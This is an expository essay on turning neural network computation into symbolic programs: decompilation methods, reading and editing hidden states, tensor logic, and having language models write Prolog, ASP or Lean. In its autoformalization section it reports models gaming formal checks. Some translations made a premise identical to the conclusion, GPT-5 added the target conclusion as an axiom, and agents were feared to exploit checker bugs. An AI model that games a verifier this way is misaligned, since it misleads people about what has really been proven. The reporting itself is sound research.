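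Nobody has decompiled a whole language model in this way. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe one, because the training data contain so much varied grammar and world knowledge. They suggest that a language model might contain separate short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads are some evidence for this. Their method also assumes that a model represents positions as GPT-2 does, and most current models don't. Size is another obstacle. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so by the same count its unpruned translation would have about 2 × 10¹⁷ variables.

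### Turning small networks into Python

The D-RASP programs still contain tables of numbers and unexplained functions. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (*Opening the AI black box*, 2024) produced ordinary Python, but from simpler networks. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read one item at a time. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, then simplifies the weights without changing what the network does.

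The next step turns the hidden states into symbols. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters, which can stand for two bits: the digit to write down and the digit to carry. Other networks store whole numbers at evenly spaced values. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the states can be written as 1.5 × n + 0.2, with n equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then lists how these symbols change with each input and searches for the simplest formula that fits the list. It puts this formula into a Python template that already contains the loop over the inputs.

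MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had kept only the tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on almost half of the tasks that the networks could do. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 of the tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo is now far behind the best models, so this comparison is weak evidence about which approach would solve more tasks today.

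When MIPS succeeds, the program covers the whole computation, including how each state leads to the next. But the method needs hidden states that fall into a few distinct clusters, and a language model's hidden states vary continuously in thousands of dimensions. The search for symbols also grows quickly with the number of bits. Two bits allow 4! = 24 ways to assign the bit patterns to the clusters, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four bits would allow 16!, or about 21 trillion. Choosing the shortest program also doesn't show whether the network itself divides the information into those particular bits.

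### Logical rules from neurons

In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) extract if-then rules instead of a step-by-step program. They tested the method on DistilBERT, a six-layer transformer pretrained on ordinary text, whose task was to sort about 5,000 Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness.

The method looks for neurons in one layer that respond more strongly to one of the classes. For each neuron, it chooses the threshold t with the highest purity:

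purity(t) = share of the class at or above t + share of the other classes below t

If 80 per cent of angry posts are at or above the threshold and 90 per cent of the others are below it, the purity is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 out of a possible 2. The best neurons for each class become predicates, which are true whenever the neuron reaches its threshold. A decision-tree algorithm then finds a compact rule for combining them, which might look like this:

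anger(x) ← p₁(x) ∧ p₂(x) ∧ ¬p₃(x)

An inference engine could run this rule, but nobody would know what p₁ means. Geng and colleagues therefore hide a keyword in the post and check whether the predicate changes from true to false. If hiding "furious" does this, they link the predicate to that word. This shows that the neuron depends on the word, but it doesn't show whether the neuron affects the model's answer.

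On four small benchmarks with simple networks, the rules agreed with the network in 90 to 93 per cent of cases. They were also short, with an average of 2.7 conditions per clause in one benchmark, compared with 27.8 for an earlier method.

The rules cover only the step from one layer's neurons to the final label. They don't show how the earlier layers compute those neurons' values from the text. They also don't show any order or structure in the later layers' computation, because they only have to reproduce its result. The threshold also discards how strongly each neuron responds. That loss may be acceptable with four possible labels, but a model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

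### Tracing a single answer in a language model

Attribution graphs apply to models that write text, but each graph explains the model's output for only one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used them on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each model, they first trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a list of features, but it learns to reproduce what the MLPs add to the residual stream. A feature in one layer can contribute to the reproduced outputs of all later MLPs, so the researchers can follow how one feature affects another without looking inside an MLP.

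With the 10-million-feature substitute in place, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as before for only about half of the test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident, so easy cases didn't raise the score.

To study a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute by adding error terms, which are the differences between its results and the real MLPs' results. They also fix the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalization at their values for that prompt. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the model, and the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's strength times a fixed weight. If the strength is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the first feature adds 1.5 to the input of the second. The attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows that lead from the words of the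 prompt through the features to the answer.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph's three main paths, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these support a feature for writing "DAG". Other features represent that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already there.

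The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads read from, which the method leaves out. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In D-RASP terms, the graph includes the results of *aggregate* but omits the *select* lines, which contain most of the algorithm in the copying program. A graph of that model writing 4 after 3 would show that the 4 came from position 3, but not the rule for choosing that position. A different string would need a new graph.

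The error terms are a second gap, since the graph doesn't show where they come from. The graphs are also large. Pruning removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People then group similar features by hand to get a diagram as simple as the one for "DAG".

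An exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the model and its substitute work the same way. The researchers therefore strengthened or weakened features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The changes were mostly in the predicted direction.

A translation of the computation would need rules that hold for all prompts. The weights between the substitute's features don't depend on the prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues used them to explain how the model adds small numbers. But they generally found these weights harder to interpret than the graphs, because many connect unrelated features.

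## Can a program read and write hidden states while the model runs?

A program can use a model's hidden states even if nobody knows the model's whole algorithm. For example, it could read two numbers from a hidden state, multiply them exactly, and write the product back before the model produces its next token. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025) describes a system that does this for arithmetic. Other researchers have designed languages in which a program reasons with the vectors themselves and decodes only the answers.

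### What a programmer needs

Code that reads hidden states needs fixed names, types, defined operations, known error rates, and stability when someone retrains the model. For comparison, a programmer who queries a customer database knows that a column is named *age*, that it holds whole numbers, and that subtracting one age from another makes sense. The programmer may also know roughly how many entries are wrong, and can expect the column to survive the next upgrade.

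Names are dependable when people choose them. The propositional probes could write WorksAs(Greg, nurse) because their designers had listed WorksAs in advance. Names that come from training are less dependable, since two runs of a sparse autoencoder can share less than a third of their features. So far, designers have also chosen the types. A probe trained to distinguish ten digits returns a digit even when the hidden state is about cats, so it needs some way to return nothing.

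Some operations, such as looking up the filler of a role or swapping one filler for another, have worked on narrow sets of tasks. Researchers know the error rates only for texts they could label in advance, and the rates may be higher on other texts. Stability is the least secure of the five, because retraining can move every concept to a new direction without changing what the model writes.

### Arithmetic in the middle of a forward pass

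Dhanraj and Eliasmith worked with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A typical question was "What is 910 mod 213?" The answer is 58, the remainder when 910 is divided by 213.

Their symbolic code is a vector symbolic algebra, a set of rules for building structured vectors that all have the same length. Like a tensor product representation, it combines every filler with its role and adds up the results. The tensor product of two vectors is a larger matrix, however, while this code uses circular convolution, which gives a vector of the original length:

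(x ⊛ y)ᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼ yᵢ₋ⱼ

The positions wrap around, so the one before the first is the last. For example, combining a digit vector (1, 2, 0) with a role vector (0, 1, 0) moves every number one place to the right and gives (0, 1, 2). Combining the result with (0, 0, 1) moves the numbers back. The real vectors contain 2,048 numbers, and undoing a combination recovers the filler only approximately, so the program picks the known digit whose vector is most similar. The whole question becomes one sum:

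```
  n1 ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0)
+ n2 ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 2 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 3)
+ problem_type ⊛ modulo
```

The system works like this:

1. At layer 17, it copies the hidden state of the question's last token.
2. A linear encoder, trained on questions with known digits, turns this state into a symbolic vector.
3. The program extracts the problem type and compares it with the eight types it has learned. If no similarity exceeds 0.8, it does nothing and the model continues as usual.
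4. Otherwise, the program extracts the six digits and runs an ordinary Python function on the two numbers.
5. It writes the result, 58, as a symbolic vector, and a linear decoder turns this into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
6. The average of this vector and the original hidden state replaces the original, and the model's remaining layers produce the answer.

At first the decoder only learned to rebuild hidden states from symbolic vectors. This wasn't enough, because the later layers normally receive a state that describes the question, and a state that describes the solution can disrupt them. Dhanraj and Eliasmith therefore trained the decoder further to make the model output the right answer. The vector the decoder writes may not resemble the model's own representation of 58. That is acceptable for a calculator, but right answers are therefore not evidence that the decoder's translation is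 faithful.

The researchers shortened larger results to their last three digits so that every answer was a single token. They compared the system with the plain model, with a prompt that told the model to reason step by step, and with LoRA, a cheap form of further training that adds small matrices to a model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Problem | Symbolic system | Plain model | Step by step | LoRA |
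|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 98.7 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 51.5 |
| Multiplication | 95.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 | 4.5 |
| Greatest common divisor | 94.2 | 62.6 | 93.2 | 74.5 |
| Least common multiple | 87.3 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| Square, then modulo | 58.9 | 7.0 | 32.7 | 5.5 |
| Bitwise AND | 91.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Bitwise XOR | 99.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Bitwise OR | 97.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Addition (not trained) | 98.2 | 100.0 | 78.8 | 46.5 |
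| Integer division (not trained) | 97.4 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 |

The paper's headline figure is that the system solved 15.4 times as many problems as step-by-step prompting and LoRA. This is an average of the ratios for individual tasks, so a few tasks on which the other methods scored near zero dominate it. On XOR, the ratio to step-by-step prompting is 90. Averaged over the eight trained tasks, the scores are 90 per cent for the symbolic system, 31 for step-by-step prompting, 21 for LoRA and 18 for the plain model. By this measure, the system solved about three to five times as many problems as the alternatives.

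The comparison is also uneven. Python did the arithmetic for the symbolic system, and the encoder had 1,000 passes through training data with labelled digits, while LoRA had one pass. No baseline tested the obvious alternative of letting the model write `910 % 213` and having Python run it. The more informative result is that a linear map can recover both numbers and the operation from a single hidden state. New encoders and decoders for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B raised its average score from 24 to 81 per cent, so the finding isn't limited to one model, though both are from the same family.

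The 0.8 threshold mostly worked. One question about integer division had a similarity of 0.57 to the modulo type, and questions about philosophy, history and five other subjects were all below the threshold.

Misread digits explain some of the failures. The encoder got 0.49 per cent of ones digits wrong, 1.2 per cent of tens and 0.57 per cent of hundreds. If these errors were independent, it would read all six digits correctly in about 95.6 per cent of questions. Modulo and XOR scored higher than that, so the errors must be unevenly spread or sometimes leave the answer unchanged. The low score for squares needs a further explanation, since Python squares numbers correctly. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that for complicated problems, a change at one layer may not be enough to redirect what the model is already computing.

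### Less regular questions

In these experiments, all questions of a type had the same wording. Dhanraj's 2025 University of Waterloo thesis, *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models*, used several wordings for each type and only 1,000 training examples. The linear encoder misread an average of 0.59 digits out of three, and the system's score over all ten types fell to 53.6 per cent, compared with 30.7 for the plain model. The wording and the amount of data changed together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

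Dhanraj then replaced the linear encoder with a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all the tokens. It misread an average of only 0.032 digits out of three, and the system scored 93.1 per cent. Writing back to the hidden states remained a weak point. On modulo questions, the encoder read over 99 per cent of digits correctly, but the model gave the right answer only 87 per cent of the time. The test sets seem to have been small, since scores such as 4.8, 8.3 and 23.8 per cent match 1 in 21, 1 in 12 and 5 in 21.

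The transformer encoder worked best at layer 2, where the model has barely begun to process the question. The encoder has four attention layers of its own, so it may be parsing the text rather than reading anything the model has computed. In that case, the program could have started from the text instead of the hidden states. The linear encoder at layer 17 can't do much parsing, so its results are better evidence about the model's hidden states, even though its scores are lower.

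The thesis describes three other uses, with results that Dhanraj calls preliminary. In the first, a language model without vision answered whether an object was in a picture, using vectors from a separate image model that had found the objects. Its accuracy was 92 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the second, the model steered an agent through an empty five-by-five grid and earned an average reward of about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for random moves and a maximum of 0.955. In the third, a symbolic vector recorded the model's failed attempts at a number puzzle. All three uses write outside information into the model without decoding a statement from its hidden states.

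### Logic with approximate matches

A program that decodes a hidden state into symbols has to settle borderline cases, such as whether tube feeding counts as eating. Several designs avoid this by keeping the vectors and defining logical operations on them.

Neural theorem provers such as NLProlog are an early example. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, kept Prolog's backward chaining and its variables, but replaced the test of whether two symbols are identical with a score:

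score = e^(−distance between their vectors)

Suppose the program has a rule about grandfatherOf and someone asks who is grandpaOf Bart. If the vectors for the two relations are 0.1 apart, the neural prover matches them with a score of e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90 and then tries to prove the rule's conditions. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and an answer gets the score of its best proof. These scores can rank proofs, but they aren't probabilities. A proof with ten matches of 0.9 scores 0.9, whereas ten independent facts that each have a probability of 0.9 are all true only 35 per cent of the time.

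Training adjusts the vectors so that proofs of known facts score highly. It can also fill in a rule template such as r(X, Y) ← s(X, Z), t(Z, Y) by learning vectors for r, s and t. The researchers then read each learned vector as the known relation whose vector is nearest. The method beat ComplEx, a neural network for predicting missing facts, on three of four datasets.

Its main drawback is the size of the search, because any two symbols match to some degree and so hardly any path fails. With 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions has a million combinations to score. Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale* that considering every path quickly becomes infeasible, even for small collections of facts. Following only the most promising paths gave them nearly the same results.

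*Language for Intelligent Machines* (Drexler, 2021) proposed a medium in which machines could write down knowledge for later use. The full report, *QNRs*, calls expressions in this medium quasilinguistic neural representations, which "upgrade words to embeddings and syntax to graphs". For example, "Cats chase dogs" might become a graph in which a vector for this kind of chasing has one arrow to a vector for the cats and another to a vector for the dogs. The arrows show who chases whom, and the vectors can express more than words could, such as how playful the chase is.

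*QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* describes a large shared store of knowledge that would complement ordinary neural networks. Machines would learn to write this knowledge as vectors linked by arrows, which differs from decoding an existing model. A program could follow the arrows exactly, but it would still need a rule for when two vectors count as the same thing. If the networks that write the vectors change over the years, later ones might also misread the older entries.

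### Tensor logic

Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, proposes a programming language whose only kind of statement is an equation between tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. A relation becomes a table of zeros and ones. Sister[x, y] is 1 if x is a sister of y, and Parent[y, z] is 1 if y is a parent of z. The rule that a parent's sister is an aunt is then:

```
Aunt[x, z] = step(Sister[x, y] Parent[y, z])
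```

The letter y appears only on the right, so the program multiplies the two entries for every y and adds up the products. If Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Cleo's parent, the product for y = Bob is 1 × 1 = 1, so Aunt[Ann, Cleo] is 1. If the rule held through two different people, the sum would be 2, so the step function turns every positive number into 1. Every rule in Datalog, the simple subset of Prolog, corresponds to an equation of this kind. The correspondence is older than Domingos's paper. For example, William Cohen's TensorLog turned Datalog rules into matrix operations in 2016.

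Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, tested tensor logic on a family tree of 1,972 people from the Bible. From 1,727 parent–child links, the program derived 33,945 ancestor–descendant pairs and reached a fixed point after 74 rounds. An ordinary Datalog engine would derive the same pairs. The ancestor table has about 3.9 million entries, and fewer than 1 per cent of them are 1, so large collections need a more compact form.

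Domingos's compact form is an embedding space. Each object gets a random vector of length 1, and a relation is the sum of the tensor products for all its pairs:

EmbParent = Σ e(parent) ⊗ e(child)

To check whether Bob is Cleo's parent, the program multiplies this matrix by the vectors for Bob and Cleo. Because long random vectors are almost perpendicular, the result is close to 1 if the pair is in the sum and close to 0 otherwise, so the program rounds at ½. If a set of N objects is stored in the same way with vectors of D numbers, the noise in each check has a standard deviation of about √(N/D). With 100 objects and vectors of 400 numbers, the standard deviation is 0.5 and roughly one check in six is wrong. Lengthening the vectors to 10,000 numbers reduces it to 0.1, and fewer than one check in a million is wrong.

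A program can apply rules to the embedded relations without decoding them first. To stop noise from building up, Domingos suggests extracting the results at intervals, rounding them to 0 or 1, and embedding them again. For random vectors, "sound reasoning in embedding space" means that the conclusions follow from the stored facts and rules, except for a small chance of error that shrinks as the vectors get longer.

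With learned vectors, similar objects have similar vectors, and a fact about one partly carries over to the other. Domingos controls this by applying a function with a temperature T to each equation:

σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

At a high temperature T, the program reasons by analogy. Domingos claims that at T = 0 it is purely deductive and doesn't hallucinate, because each object then matches only itself. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this. If cats and lions have a similarity of 0.3, lowering T to 0.1 raises the result to 0.95, and at T = 0 they match completely. Subtracting ½ from the similarity first would separate cats from lions, but two objects with a similarity of 0.6 would still match completely at T = 0.

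Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, accept that tensor logic is exact at T = 0, but only if the learned vectors are nearly perpendicular. These vectors act as separate symbols and no longer encode similarities, such as the one between cats and lions. A rule can therefore use similarity or be exact, but not both, although one program can contain rules of both kinds. Rocha and colleagues also point out that a table of fixed size covers a fixed list of objects. Adding a person requires a new row and column, and Prolog terms that can grow without limit don't fit at all. Domingos notes that supporting such terms would require adding unification to tensor logic.

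The results with learned vectors are weaker than the result with the family tree. Shah and Zadrozny trained a small network on which city is the capital of which country and which country is in which region. They list results for seven of the 245 capitals in the data, and chaining the two relations gave the right continent for all seven. On a larger collection with 14,541 objects, they removed 2,000 direct links from the training data and tried to recover 1,000 of them, each from a chain of two other links. The right object came first in 24 per cent of cases and was in the top ten in 52 per cent. Some of the misses are due to the test, which counts only one object as correct even when a chain leads to several. On standard prediction of missing links, the method scored 0.307, where 1 means always ranking the right answer first. The best specialized systems score 0.478.

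None of these experiments used hidden states from a language model. Domingos shows that about a dozen tensor equations can express an entire transformer, but those equations restate the network's arithmetic. Someone would still have to find out which of its numbers represent a concept such as cats.

### How errors build up

Rounding works in tensor logic because it turns a noisy 0.93 back into the original 1, but it can't correct a wrong symbol. If an encoder maps 842 to the symbol 843, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is exact. Rocha and colleagues state the general rule that a result is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to produce it.

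Suppose each step succeeds 90.3 per cent of the time, which was the average for edits to hidden states in GPT-OSS. If the steps are independent, the chance that ten in a row succeed is

0.903¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

For a 90 per cent chance of getting through all ten, each step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

This calculation counts only the steps that read or write hidden states, because deductions inside a logic engine are exact. A program that reads one fact and makes ten deductions from it has a 90.3 per cent chance of success, compared with 36 per cent for a program that needs ten separately decoded facts. Reading once and then doing as much as possible in symbols, as Dhanraj and Eliasmith's system does, is therefore better than going back and forth between the program and the model.

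The steps may not be independent, either. If they all fail on the same 9.7 per cent of sentences, perhaps those with unusual grammar, a chain of ten steps still succeeds on the other 90.3 per cent.

Checking helps if the program can do something about a failure. If it detects every failure and can make one independent second attempt, a step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.097² ≈ 0.991, and ten steps succeed 91 per cent of the time. If it detects only half the failures, ten steps succeed 58 per cent of the time. Some checks take little computation, such as multiplying a quotient by the divisor to check a division, or rejecting a reading in which one person has two ages. These checks would miss 843 read in place of 842 if both values make sense. Stopping when a check fails reduces the number of wrong answers, but also the number of answers overall.

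Redundancy means taking several readings and going with the majority. With three independent readings, the majority is right 97.4 per cent of the time, and all ten steps succeed 77 per cent of the time. The readings would have to come from different layers, different wordings of the text, or encoders trained on different data, because the same encoder gives the same result each time it runs on the same hidden state. Even these readings may share mistakes. If the model's hidden states represent the wrong meaning of a sentence, all three readings can agree on that meaning.

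### Would the translation work for another model?

Dhanraj and Eliasmith had to train a new encoder for each model. This would take less work if all good models arranged their concepts in the same way. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models are moving in this direction, with networks trained on different data, even text and images, converging on a shared statistical model of the world.

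The paper's main measure lists each item's nearest neighbours in two models' embedding spaces and calculates the average fraction that appear on both lists. If each list has ten items and they share 1.6 on average, the score is 0.16. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. The paper leaves open whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

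In 2025 Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang, Vitaly Shmatikov and John Morris presented vec2vec, which translates between the embedding spaces of two models without needing any text whose vectors are known in both. The method requires that a second network be unable to distinguish the translated vectors from the target model's real ones, and that translating a vector there and back return the original. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. This is strong evidence that the spaces have a similar shape. But the experiments translated vectors that each summarize a whole text, not the hidden states of a model while it is writing.

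In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić narrowed the hypothesis. They reported that common similarity measures give larger networks higher scores simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the similarity in overall shape disappeared, but the similarity in which items are neighbours remained. Two models may therefore both place cats close to dogs but differ in how far they place both from chairs.

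Even a perfect match in shape between two models would pair their vectors without naming them, so it wouldn't supply shared symbols. If both models arrange the days of the week in a circle, the circles fit together in 14 ways (seven rotations and seven mirror images), and only one of them pairs every day with itself. Other concepts, such as weekends, could identify the correct pairing, but only if both models relate them to the days in the same way. The match also wouldn't determine a concept's boundaries, such as whether tube feeding counts as eating.

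Small differences in direction can also matter to a program. A cosine similarity of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, and two sentences that differ only in the word "not" can easily be closer than that. So a translated vector might be good enough to find documents on the same subject but not to decide whether a patient has an allergy.

Matching shapes could still save a lot of labelling. If people have named the directions in one model's space, a map from that space to its successor's could carry the names over. Programmers would have to measure the error rates again for the new model before relying on the old code.

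## Is it better to have the model write the logic program itself?

Language models can write in formal languages, so a program can get symbols from a model without reading its hidden states. The model translates a problem from ordinary language into Prolog or a similar language, and an exact engine derives the answer. Researchers call this translation autoformalization. It uses the model's normal output, so nobody has to train an encoder or find the concepts again when a new model replaces the old one. This approach is the main alternative to decoding the embedding space, and it is much more developed.

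### From a question to a program

A typical prompt contains an instruction, an example of a correct translation and the new problem. Suppose the problem is "Fae is a cat. Every cat is a carnivore. Is Fae a carnivore?" The model writes two clauses and a query:

```
cat(fae).
carnivore(X) :- cat(X).
?- carnivore(fae).
```

Prolog derives carnivore(fae) from the rule and the fact, and answers "yes". Chance can affect the model's translation, but not the inference.

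Suppose the problem is "Fae is a carnivore. Every cat is a carnivore. Is Fae a cat?" It doesn't follow that Fae is a cat, since Fae might be a dog. But if the model writes the rule backwards, as cat(X) :- carnivore(X), Prolog derives cat(fae) and answers "yes". Prolog gives no error message, because the program is valid and the answer follows from it.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such mistakes in 303 logic problems that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated into Lean. Lean is a language for mathematical proofs, and a small program called its kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid. One problem contained the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The question was whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A faithful translation needs a rule that connects an event with the place that hosts it. DeepSeek-R1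 instead wrote:

```
axiom usMedals : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
theorem goal : wonMostMedals US lastOlympic
```

The premise is now identical to the conclusion, so the proof is trivial and Lean accepts it. The answer, "True", was also correct, so comparing answers wouldn't have revealed the mistake either. GPT-5 kept Tokyo and the Olympics separate and couldn't prove the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but reported "Uncertain".

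Such cases were fairly rare when a model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. When the models were free to choose the answer, 94 to 98 per cent of their "true" or "false" answers were correct. Kim and colleagues also asked them to prove each conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. Both proofs can succeed only if the two translations differ or the premises contradict each other. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof.

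Separating the translation from the proof moved the problem elsewhere. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, most often the very conclusion it was meant to prove. A simple comparison of the two stages reveals these additions, but not premises that the model mistranslated at the start.

### The choice of formal language

Two systems from 2023 established the approach. Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, has a language model write input for a symbolic solver and sends the solver's error messages back to the model for correction. LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, translates a problem into first-order logic several times, runs the theorem prover Prover9 on each version, and takes the most common answer.

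Neither result shows how much the formal language matters. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four notations on seven models. Pyke is a simple language of if-then rules. Answer set programming (ASP) also uses rules, but its solver can return several alternative sets of conclusions. The other two, NLTK and FOL, are notations for first-order logic, and Prover9 solves both. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on two sets of artificial logic problems:

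| Model | Pyke | ASP | NLTK | FOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 61.0 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 39.9 | 35.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama-8B | 20.8 | 6.8 | 54.9 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 1.4 | 24.0 | 15.8 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 53.4 | 63.7 | 59.4 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.2 | 78.3 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3 | 88.8 | 80.3 | 85.5 |
| All seven | 45.8 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 65.3 |

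FOL had the highest average, but no language was best for every model. NLTK and FOL express the same logic and use the same prover, so they differ only in notation. The gap between them averages five points, which is small enough that chance could explain it. The gaps between Pyke and the others are much larger, but some of Pyke's failures had nothing to do with logic, such as when models left out line breaks that it requires.

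Beiser and colleagues split accuracy into two parts:

overall accuracy = share of programs that run × share of those that give the right answer

If 80 per cent of the programs run and 75 per cent of those are right, overall accuracy is 60 per cent. When a program can't run, the solver returns an error and the model can try again, but the solver can't detect mistakes such as a rule written backwards.

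These models are now old, and the strongest, DeepSeek-V3, hardly needed a solver for such easy problems. At best, it got 99.8 per cent right by reasoning step by step in English. Harder problems are a better test. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five models write ASP for six benchmarks. After each run, the model received the solver's output and either rewrote the program or accepted the answer. Average accuracy rose from 51.3 per cent without the solver to 78.0 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all the logic puzzles with a 12-by-12 grid when it used ASP, having solved none by itself.

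ASP, like Prolog, can also handle rules with exceptions, such as the rule that a bird flies unless it is known to be a penguin. On one benchmark of such reasoning, the models had to decide whether a conclusion holds in every possible set of conclusions. With a solver, their average score rose from 59.0 to 90.5 per cent. But on another benchmark, which explicitly stated which of the conflicting rules took priority, the average fell slightly with a solver, from 84.7 to 82.4 per cent.

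The best language therefore depends on the problem as well as the model. Beiser and colleagues left Pyke and ASP out of their tests on a third dataset because standard logic programs can't practically express its problems. Anyone designing an intermediate representation for hidden states would also have to choose a language, but with less evidence, since they couldn't simply run the problems in each language and count correct answers.

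### What computer-checked mathematics has achieved

The best evidence for having the model write the logic program itself comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model. Around 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics.

The code still needs checking. Xena lists questions to ask about any such proof, beginning with whether the formal statement matches the one in ordinary language. This is an attempt at Fermat's last theorem:

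```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can then succeed. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

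On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

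De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them has been proven to accept only consistent sets of axioms and theorems, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people feared an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he hadn't seen an agent try this without being told to.

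The proof came without a readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide, but it takes the central inequality from the Lean code and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses without proving them outright. So mathematicians could be sure of the theorem before they understood the proof, and without any information about Claude's hidden states.

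Most problems don't come with a statement that experts have already vetted. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on a whole logic textbook. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, passed on only 20.3 per cent of items. Letting models revise their work with tools raised the share of translations that compiled, but not the share that were correct. Ordinary language is harder still, because no library defines phrases such as "a reasonable delay" or "a design by Max". In one problem that Kim and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a second language model that checked the translation missed the mistake.

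### Questioning a model to build a logic program

In the methods described so far, the facts came from the problem. Dávila Quintero (2025), in *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs*, proposes getting facts and rules from the model as well. In this view, training compiles knowledge into a network's weights, and someone could "decompile" the model by asking it questions and storing its answers as a logic program. A logic engine would then do the reasoning, and the model would only translate between the engine and the user.

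In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 received four examples of messages that someone had read or skipped, with details such as the author and the length. It wrote two rules:

```
skip if long
read if short
```

These rules fit all four examples, and anyone can check them without the model. But the evidence for them was in the prompt, so we learn little from them about what the model had stored. In another experiment, DeepSeek V3 wrote test cases for an Australian tax law in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a Prolog engine can run. The facts it produced, such as "asset bitcoin belongs to Alice", were mostly in the right form but needed corrections and additions before they would run.

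Having the model write the logic program could make it much cheaper to build something like Cyc, whose staff wrote millions of assertions by hand. The engine can reject invalid syntax, and it can detect contradictions if the language can express them. Someone still has to check the rules against an outside source, because the engine can't detect plausible falsehoods. Dávila Quintero calls such falsehoods an open problem.

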